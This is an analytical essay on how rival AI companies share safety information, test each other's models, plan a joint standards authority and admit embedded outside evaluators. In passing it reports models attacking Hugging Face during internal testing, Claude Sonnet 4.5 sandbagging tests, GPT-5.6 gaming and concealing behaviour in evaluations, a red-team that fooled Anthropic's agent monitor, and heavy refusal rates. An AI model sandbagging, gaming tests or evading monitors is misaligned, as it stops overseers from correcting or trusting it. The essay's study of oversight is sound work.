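The chemical industry shows that a regulator isn't enough by itself. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated chemical companies throughout, but their association never inspected anyone, so it had no findings to pass on. SEMATECH managed without a regulator, and in ASIAS the regulator helped mostly by promising not to punish. The counter-argument therefore holds for bodies that ask members to do something burdensome, but much less for those that only help them share. With so few cases, this is only a reasonable guess.

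The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' consortium, is not backed by shared liability or operating licences. The companies also compete much more fiercely than the utilities did. While INPO was building its authority, most American utilities had a monopoly in their own territory and charged regulated prices, so a utility lost few customers by showing a neighbour its problems. Part of the nuclear industry is now becoming more competitive, as start-ups with rival reactor designs compete for investors. Place told Gallier that INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of these start-ups so that they can talk to it.

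## What do the AI companies' common bodies do now?

The Frontier Model Forum is a consortium that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members only partly overlap with the signatories of the White House accord. Amazon and Microsoft didn't sign the accord, and two signatories, Nvidia and SpaceX, aren't in the Forum. No Chinese company is a member.

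The founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised safety research, shared tests and a public library of solutions. The founders planned a charter, an executive board drawn from the companies and an outside advisory board. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members, and its executive director is Chris Meserole, who came from the Brookings Institution. In its first year, the founders and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a separate fund for outside safety researchers.

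The Forum's main jobs are to bring the companies' experts together and carry information between them. Unlike INPO, which inspects the nuclear utilities, it doesn't inspect its members. Being paid by its members doesn't make the Forum weak, since the utilities pay for INPO too.

### What members tell each other

In March 2025 all the member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share certain information about risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

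- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone get past a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and data poisoning, which corrupts the material a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind an attack and what methods they use.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

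The Forum hasn't published how an item gets from one member to the others, but its earlier practice gives some idea. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about them.

Suppose Anthropic's testers find a prompt that makes most companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. Anthropic would check that the prompt falls into one of the three categories and send it through the Forum's confidential channel. Engineers at the other companies would then try it on their own models and block it. It isn't public whether the Forum's staff read the prompt on the way, whether they remove Anthropic's name, or whether all five other members receive it.

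Recipients may use shared information only for purposes the agreement allows. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine such purposes, including detecting attacks, testing models, improving safeguards and fixing known safety gaps in training. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Release dates, prices and training plans don't fit any of the three categories of information the agreement covers, so it leaves out most of what a company would need to know before joining a slowdown.

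Capabilities of concern are the awkward category to share, because a warning about what a new model can do also shows rivals how far its developer has got. The limits on using shared information can't fully solve this, because engineers who learn that something is possible can't forget it when they return to other work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the material to build sets of test questions and to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions that both legitimate researchers and attackers might ask. It planned to try sharing with frontier AI companies outside the Forum. In May it still described the sharing as a pilot among its six members, though it said the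 first year had led to concrete improvements in their safety and security.

It gave no figures in either document, so one member may have sent hundreds of jailbreaks and another none. ASIAS, by contrast, has a public count of its safety improvements.

The agreement is also unpublished, so outsiders can't answer several basic questions about it. The Forum calls the sharing voluntary, but a member might still have promised to pass on the most serious findings within a certain time. It isn't clear who decides whether an item qualifies, or what happens to a company that uses a rival's warning to improve a product. The Forum has a good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules for exchanging them.

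### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its May brief the Forum argued that people confuse three different activities when they ask AI companies to be open about risks.

| | Who tells whom | When | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Companies, researchers and governments tell each other | Continuously, before anything has gone wrong | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | A company tells an authority, usually because the law requires it | After an event that meets a set definition | Oversight |
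| Incident response | The company's own teams work with whoever is affected | During the incident | Containing the damage and recovering |

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and starts attacking another company's servers. Shutting the agent down and warning the victim are incident response. Telling a government agency is incident reporting. If the developer later tells its rivals how the agent escaped, so that they can check their own test environments, that is information sharing. If engineers catch the agent before it escapes, the developer might never tell the authorities, but its rivals would still benefit from hearing about the near miss.

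The Forum worried that mandatory reporting rules could discourage companies from sharing information voluntarily. If telling peers about a near miss creates a legal duty to report it, a company's lawyers will advise it to keep quiet. ASIAS addressed the same fear among airlines by making its system non-punitive. The Forum also warned that vague definitions of an "incident" would cause serious reports to be lost among trivial ones.

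The Forum recommended that regulators write narrow definitions with input from the companies and allow enough time for thorough analysis. These are sensible points, and following them would help regulators get better reports. But they come from companies that would have to do the reporting, and they would also mean that companies report less and later.

None of the three activities would let one company check another's promise to slow down.

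### Keeping copiers out

In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI began using the Forum to share information about distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its outputs. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*, citing Bloomberg, describes this as an effort to protect the companies' commercial edge against cheaper Chinese competitors.

Someone who wants to copy an AI model can open thousands of accounts, ask the model an enormous number of questions and train their own model on the answers. If OpenAI notices and closes the accounts, they can start again at Google. Google will catch them sooner if OpenAI has described what gave the accounts away.

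The safety argument is that a distilled copy may learn a model's skills, such as finding software flaws, without learning its refusal to help criminals. The commercial argument is at least as strong. OpenAI told the US government that distillation could reduce revenues across the industry, and some American businesses were already trying Chinese models because they cost less to run.

When OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, well before the companies started sharing information about such copying, many commentators pointed out that OpenAI had trained its own models on other people's writing without asking them. That charge of hypocrisy doesn't show that distilled models are safe. A better objection to the sharing is that customers benefit from cheap models, so three leading sellers who cooperate to keep copies off the market may be protecting their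 prices as well as the public.

The Forum's rules don't make clear whether the agreement was meant to cover distillation. Distillation could count as a threat, because that category includes unauthorised access to models, but the Forum didn't list it among its examples in May. Shared information is supposed to be used only for safety and security, but outsiders can't check whether it is.

The distillation episode suggests that the companies will use a common channel when it suits them. Each loses money to copiers, and none gives up an advantage by describing the accounts it has closed. A promise to delay a release is much harder to make, so their cooperation on distillation is weak evidence of whether the Forum could arrange one.

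### Testing each other without a go-between

Rival developers can sometimes test each other's models without an intermediary. In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and in August both published the results. Each turned off some of its external safeguards so that the other's tests could run properly.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation and willingness to help people do harm, among other things. The o3 and o4-mini models, which reason at length before answering, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. Every model from either company except o3 flattered users to some degree.

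In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On hard factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but also made more things up.

These results are more convincing than a company's report on itself, because each tester had a commercial reason to look for faults in the other's product. That motive could also have made the testers unfair, but each company found areas where the other's models did better than its own. The comparison was still not neutral, because each company had designed its tests while working on its own models, and a model can do badly on an unfamiliar test for reasons that have little to do with safety.

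The 2025 exercise was possible because anyone with an account can question a released model, so no company had to show a rival its training plans or unreleased systems. It also depended on goodwill, which was limited. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken a ban on using it to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. The companies came close to agreeing on further tests in 2026, so the exercise had not become routine.

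In September 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters in Washington that the company had been working more directly with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Lehane thought collective safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption first, and compared the work to airlines' decades of cooperation. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because airlines cooperate through ASIAS, which is itself an intermediary.

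A bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give companies a limited antitrust exemption to share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would cover much of what passes through the Forum, but not an agreement to slow down.

### A standards authority without a launch date

The September cooperation included plans for a new body. Demis Hassabis wanted the standards body he proposed in July to vet models before release and to be able to slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published detailed proposals within five weeks, and the proposals were remarkably similar.

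At first, the companies wanted the government involved. The fullest public account is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the American news site The Information. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

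By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors.

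Hassabis's power to slow the industry isn't among the reported tasks. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) observed that nobody had set out how the authority would enforce anything. The companies also hadn't decided whether the authority would test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubted it had the resources to keep up.

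Membership was another open question. The companies expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, and to add them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry, because three leading companies would write the tests that smaller competitors had to pass. Zuckerberg's objection to a coordinated slowdown is a simpler reason for the companies to start without Meta. Meta belongs to the Forum, which may be partly why the three companies want a second body.

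A person who had worked with the Forum was more sceptical, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to respond to public worry, whether or not it solves the problem.

For senior posts, the working group considered people including Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised President Biden on science. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. Her expertise would be useful, but METR evaluates AI companies, so she could end up helping to write the conditions for accrediting her own organisation. The working group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

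By early December the companies had not announced a launch, but the White House had set dates for the promises in its accord. The six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The dates are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Unless the authority opens very quickly, the companies will choose their auditors before anyone can accredit them, and set their own minimum standards before common ones exist.

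Unlike INPO, the Forum and the planned authority have no inspectors of their own and no way to make a bad result expensive. Unlike ASIAS, the Forum has no neutral organisation to hold the data and no regulator that has promised not to punish contributors. The authority's accredited auditors would be the closest substitute for inspectors, but under the accord they would report to the audited company's board rather than to its peers.

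## What can evaluators working inside several companies establish?

Outside evaluators have started work at two of the three companies that are planning the standards authority. METR has had a team of six at Anthropic since October 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which looks for models that scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies what happens inside a model as it works; and Transluce, a non-profit research lab. All four can read records that no rival will see, so they may be able to tell whether a company keeps its promises.

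### Why testing a finished model isn't enough

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested AI models shortly before release, through an interface like the one customers use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses some of the worst risks. Companies use new models internally long before selling them, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. The danger also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors watch every copy of a model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave better when they do.

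Apollo has run into this last problem repeatedly. According to the summaries in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed in tests in September 2025. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before.

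*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what an evaluator can find from inside a company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to check it, a flaw that nobody could have discovered by asking Claude questions.

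METR's next visit was harder. It spent six days at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigating the Hugging Face attack. The investigators couldn't question the model involved, and they had so many records to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes.

### Checking a promise without showing the records

Anthropic has decided to wait 14 days before its researchers use a newly trained frontier model, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI can't confirm that Anthropic is doing this. An evaluator with access to Anthropic's records could count the days between the end of a model's training and the first research job that used it. She could then tell OpenAI that Anthropic had waited the 14 days without revealing how it trained the model or what the model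 can do, though OpenAI would learn that a new model exists. If she did the same at OpenAI, each company would have a reason to believe the other.

An evaluator's report that she found no breach is more informative when she can detect more breaches. In the assurance game with the payoffs used earlier, a company should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that its rival will too. Suppose the company starts at 1/2, and the evaluator never accuses a rival that kept its promise but catches one that broke it with probability d. After she reports no breach, the chance that the rival kept its promise is ½ / (½ + ½(1 − d)) = 1/(2 − d), which reaches 2/3 when d is 1/2. An evaluator who would catch half of all breaches can therefore give the company enough confidence to slow down, but one who would catch a tenth of them raises its confidence only to about 53%.

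If a company knows which tenth of its work an evaluator can see, it can break its promise to a rival elsewhere, and her report can't show whether it kept that promise. An evaluator who can choose what to inspect, without warning, is much more useful than one who receives a fixed set of files.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could eventually check promises to slow down. They recommend starting with how a company monitors its AI agents, what it allows them to do, and whether its models behave as intended.

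Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of verifying is premature. Companies don't make standard safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, she argues, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to certifying that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to checking a 14-day wait, which requires only dates and complete records. The objection would apply in full to a promise that says "we will wait until the model is safe."

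Apollo's response is to make companies state claims that evaluators can test, an approach that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out. At OpenAI it is examining four:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls.
2. Models do not attempt subversion even in tests designed to provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
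4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

### Who is inside, and on what terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's arrangement with METR, and Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) quotes the limits on redaction. The terms for the other two evaluators in the table come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

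| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Duration | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training checkpoints (saved versions of a model), training data, monitoring records, and some researchers | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
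| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, in one report |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce also may not publish results on unreleased models |

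METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns by trial and reward), and it can set its own priorities within that run. It has also provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire, which reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI, mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers so they can make improvements. That makes it closer to a contractor than an inspector, though it will also publish some findings.

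Apollo's terms show how a company can let evaluators into its offices and still control what information gets out. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence for a conclusion, which leaves readers to take the conclusion on trust. A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor stopped working for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

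The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company withhold a true account that has no written record. Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case, because OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved contacts with METR. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

Apollo can also publicly explain the conditions it worked under and the questions it couldn't answer, which it calls "meta-transparency" and considers an essential part of the deal. Readers who know that Apollo never saw a model's training data can at least give less weight to its conclusions about that model. Transluce has a similar right and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

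### Has OpenAI kept Altman's pledge?

On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted evaluators to examine and seven principles for them to follow. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle gave the company time to fix problems before evaluators published them. The November agreements gave each evaluator whatever access OpenAI thought that evaluator's assessment needed.

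OpenAI says it gives evaluators some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible. The company calls this a first phase and presents it as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds that claim plausible, since the accord asked only for an independent external auditor or evaluator. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and he suspects the company is retreating from it.

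Two of the four evaluators have described limits on their access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Apollo thought its terms fell short of a credible embedded evaluation. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at another group, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer.

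OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise, taken in its ordinary meaning. An employee who notices something odd can usually look into it, but Transluce has to ask OpenAI for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI may still keep the promise, since it and Transluce plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access. Until then, Apollo is in nearly the same position as the evaluator who can see only a tenth of a rival's work.

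### What METR has established at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an evaluator can disagree with its host in public. In May 2026, METR examined part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risks of using AI to do AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the models that METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk.

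METR assessed Anthropic's next report in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This is close to what a safety agreement would need, because METR compared a company's conduct with a standard the company had announced. However, the standard was Anthropic's own, and METR did not give a definite yes or no on whether the models had crossed the threshold.

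Evaluators working inside a company can share their conclusions more easily than the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it, so outsiders can't easily judge whether METR weighed it correctly.

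For both November reviews, Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it described in October. The reviews may have come under a different agreement, but anyone relying on METR's word would want to know which rules applied.

METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and OpenAI has since widened it.

### Government institutes that test several companies' models

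Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (both formerly called AI safety institutes), already see models from competing companies. In late 2024 they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked on outside testing with both bodies and with METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave assessors early versions of o3 as well as the versions it was preparing to release.

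These institutes don't depend on the companies for money, and they can consult government experts on biological weapons or cyberattacks who couldn't share what they know with a private evaluator. But they have mainly tested models, so they can run into the same problem as Apollo. According to *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* (Callahan, July 2026), the British institute, METR and Apollo all found signs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reasoned about its tests and concealed its behaviour, and the US government cleared the model for release. Apollo had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. The two findings are compatible, but the signs of concealment make Apollo's finding about risk less reassuring.

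The American institute might also struggle to referee a slowdown, because it belongs to a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of China.

### How far the comparison with bank examiners goes

Anthropic has taken up Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. American regulators place examiners in the largest banks all year to read records and question managers, so the examiners can notice a dangerous bet before it fails. The public can't inspect a bank's loans, and a bank would not want its competitors to see them. The same is true of AI companies' training records, so the comparison fits well up to this point.

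Evaluators inside AI companies have less power than bank examiners. American law requires banks to let examiners in, and regulators can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its managers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Critics quoted in 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) want stronger government supervision for similar reasons. Transluce can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to go to a government body eventually, when a serious problem remains unresolved.

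Embedded evaluators have one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are confidential. METR can tell the public that Anthropic's argument is weak, and Anthropic's reputation would suffer to some degree if it then removed METR. That risk may deter a company that wants a good reputation for safety, but it would have less effect on one that had never cared about its reputation. Legal power doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed in time either. The Federal Reserve's supervisors had identified faults at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review found that they hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

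Regulators also examine many banks and grade them all on the same scale, so they can tell which ones are unusually weak.

### No common standard, and no reports to rivals

No evaluator yet uses inside access to compare how careful AI companies are. METR is the obvious candidate because it now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has been measuring how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and looking for misbehaviour in one training run at OpenAI. Those results can't show which company is more careful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators need repeatable tests as well as access.

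The closest thing to a shared exercise is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, asked each to approve what METR could disclose, then published one report on the overall risk. METR designed the exercise so that it could repeat it periodically, and a fixed list of questions could make the results comparable.

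Other comparisons are looser. Apollo has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but it looked for somewhat different things each time. The Future of Life Institute grades companies against a common list, but it works from outside, using published information and the companies' own answers. The AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' association, has a standard, AEF-1, which covers the conditions evaluators work under, not how well companies behave.

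No company or evaluator has announced an arrangement for telling one company whether another is keeping a promise, and some of the current terms for evaluators would hinder such an arrangement. Transluce can't publish results on OpenAI's unreleased models, which a slowdown would delay. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because it might help competitors.

OpenAI's executives can read METR's public reports on Anthropic, but those reports come out too late to help them decide whether to wait. METR's view that Anthropic might have crossed its early-warning threshold concerned the models of 15 July, and METR published it on 5 November.

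## What do people who talk or move between companies carry with them?

An OpenAI engineer who wants more recent news about Anthropic than METR's reports provide can message a friend there. Researchers at the rival companies have often worked together before, and some have worked for several of them. These people act as informal intermediaries, carrying practical knowledge, opinions about whose word can be trusted, and occasionally secrets.

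### Steelmakers who took each other's calls

Mini-mills melt scrap steel in electric furnaces and roll it into bars and other shapes. By the 1980s many American mini-mills competed with each other. Von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven of the companies for *Cooperation Between Rivals* and found that ten routinely traded confidential know-how with other mills, including some direct competitors. Some had trained another company's workers for free or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. He included the eleventh company, Quanex, only because other managers had named it as an exception. Quanex's managers told him they had nothing to learn from the others.

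Individual engineers did the trading. An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer refused if the answer was vital to his own company. Otherwise he usually helped, provided the caller seemed likely to know something useful in return. Nobody kept a tally, but people who had received help felt strongly obliged to return the favor. Top managers knew about the trading and set only general guidelines.

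Von Hippel used the prisoner's dilemma to explain why rival mills profited from trading know-how. In his example, two mills each know one trick that the other doesn't. A mill earns R from a trick that both know, and R + ΔR from a trick that only it knows.

| | Rival shares | Rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Mill shares** | 2R each | Mill R, rival 2R + ΔR |
| **Mill keeps quiet** | Mill 2R + ΔR, rival R | R + ΔR each |

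If R is 3 and ΔR is 1, two mills that share know-how earn 6 each, and two that don't earn 4 each. A mill that takes its rival's know-how and gives nothing back earns 7 once, but the rival will then stop sharing with it, so regular trading earns more over time. If R is 1 and ΔR is 3, the mills earn 2 each by sharing and 4 each by not sharing, so neither should trade.

Most know-how belongs to the first case, because a competent engineer could work it out alone given some time and money. But it can become more valuable when a deadline is close, because rivals have no time to rediscover it. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they shared freely until a competition for a big government contract approached, then stopped until somebody had won.

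Engineers also misjudged which knowledge was vital to their employers. One company earned an extra $140 a ton on a shape that no other mini-mill could roll, until its production staff explained the method to a competitor at an industry meeting, infuriating the sales department.

Von Hippel relied on managers' accounts of their own know-how trading, which he couldn't check, though the ten companies' accounts were detailed and very similar. He found little trading among makers of powdered metal, and in some other industries engineers traded without their managers necessarily approving. So the steelmakers show that rivals can share a great deal, but sharing on that scale may not be typical.

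AI companies have know-how of both kinds. A fix for a fault in the software that monitors AI agents is like most of the steelmakers' tricks in that a rival's engineers could find it themselves, and everyone is safer if they have it. Von Hippel suggested that rivals may gain from sharing information about safety hazards, such as the dangers of dioxin in the chemical industry. A training method that makes a model much more capable is worth more as a secret, and so is a release date. The aerospace engineers' behaviour is a bad sign for coordination, because two AI companies about to launch competing models resemble two bidders for one contract. Their engineers may stop talking just when a joint delay would be most useful.

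### Trusting a person and trusting a company

A buyer may trust a salesman much more than the company he works for. Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) measured trust between individuals and trust between organisations separately in *Does Trust Matter?*, a study of 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers in the electrical equipment industry. Zaheer and Harris (2006) describe trust between organisations as the extent to which an organisation's members collectively trust another organisation. The 1998 study found that the two kinds of trust were related but distinct, and that they affected negotiations and performance in different ways. The data partly supported the idea that trust improves performance, though not quite in the predicted form.

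An Anthropic researcher who trusts a former colleague at OpenAI has good reason to believe what the colleague says about her own intentions, but much less reason to conclude that OpenAI will delay a release. The colleague may not attend the meeting where executives decide, and she may have left OpenAI by then. In the assurance game, a mediator who was right 60% of the time couldn't persuade a doubtful company to wait, and a friend guessing at her employer's plans may do no better. She is more useful for arranging contact between the companies, because she knows which of her managers takes safety seriously and can get him to answer a rival's email.

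Personal trust probably does even less to create trust between rival AI companies than between buyers and suppliers, because buyers and suppliers mostly want each other to stay in business and rivals often don't.

### News that travels back

Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, asked whether an employee's move to another company teaches the old employer something as well as the new one. They studied 154 semiconductor companies and found 450 moves by inventors between them from 1980 to 1994. American patents must cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations are a partial record of who learned from whom.

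Corredoira and Rosenkopf found that after a company lost an inventor, it became more likely to cite the patents of the company that had hired that inventor. They controlled for alliances between the two companies, inventors who had moved in the opposite direction, and how much one had cited the other before. They suggested that the inventor may have kept talking to friends at the old company, or that those friends may have paid more attention to the new employer's published work. The second explanation doesn't require anyone to reveal confidential information.

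The effect was stronger when the two companies were far apart. Neighbouring companies already had other ways to learn about each other, so one more departure added less. Several of the leading AI companies have offices within an hour's drive of each other around San Francisco, and a researcher who moves between two of them probably tells her old colleagues little that they wouldn't have heard socially. A move between San Francisco and London might give them more new information.

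In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes deliberately using recruitment to send a message to other companies. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in X, "almost without fail".

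The message is more believable than a press release because the person delivering it has just turned down a job. But the only evidence that it works comes from Amodei, who benefits from the story, and a new recruit has a reason to repeat what the boss suggested. The message can also cover only practices that outsiders can already see. Someone who has not yet started at Anthropic can tell OpenAI that she liked the promise of a 14-day wait before researchers use a new model, but she can't say whether Anthropic keeps it.

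### Twelve hundred signatures

On 28 July 2026 employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that companies might soon automate AI research, that systems could then improve faster than people's ability to control them, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

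akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list made that day, counts 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 were anonymous. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had passed 1,200 when Fortune (2026) reported the story, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave a figure of 1,324. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

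Seventy people on the first day's list added comments, and many of them had reservations:

- Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take, and hoped they would not be "expansive or excessive".
- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a start-up, warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands.
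- Brandon Houghton of OpenAI feared that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced ones out of sight.
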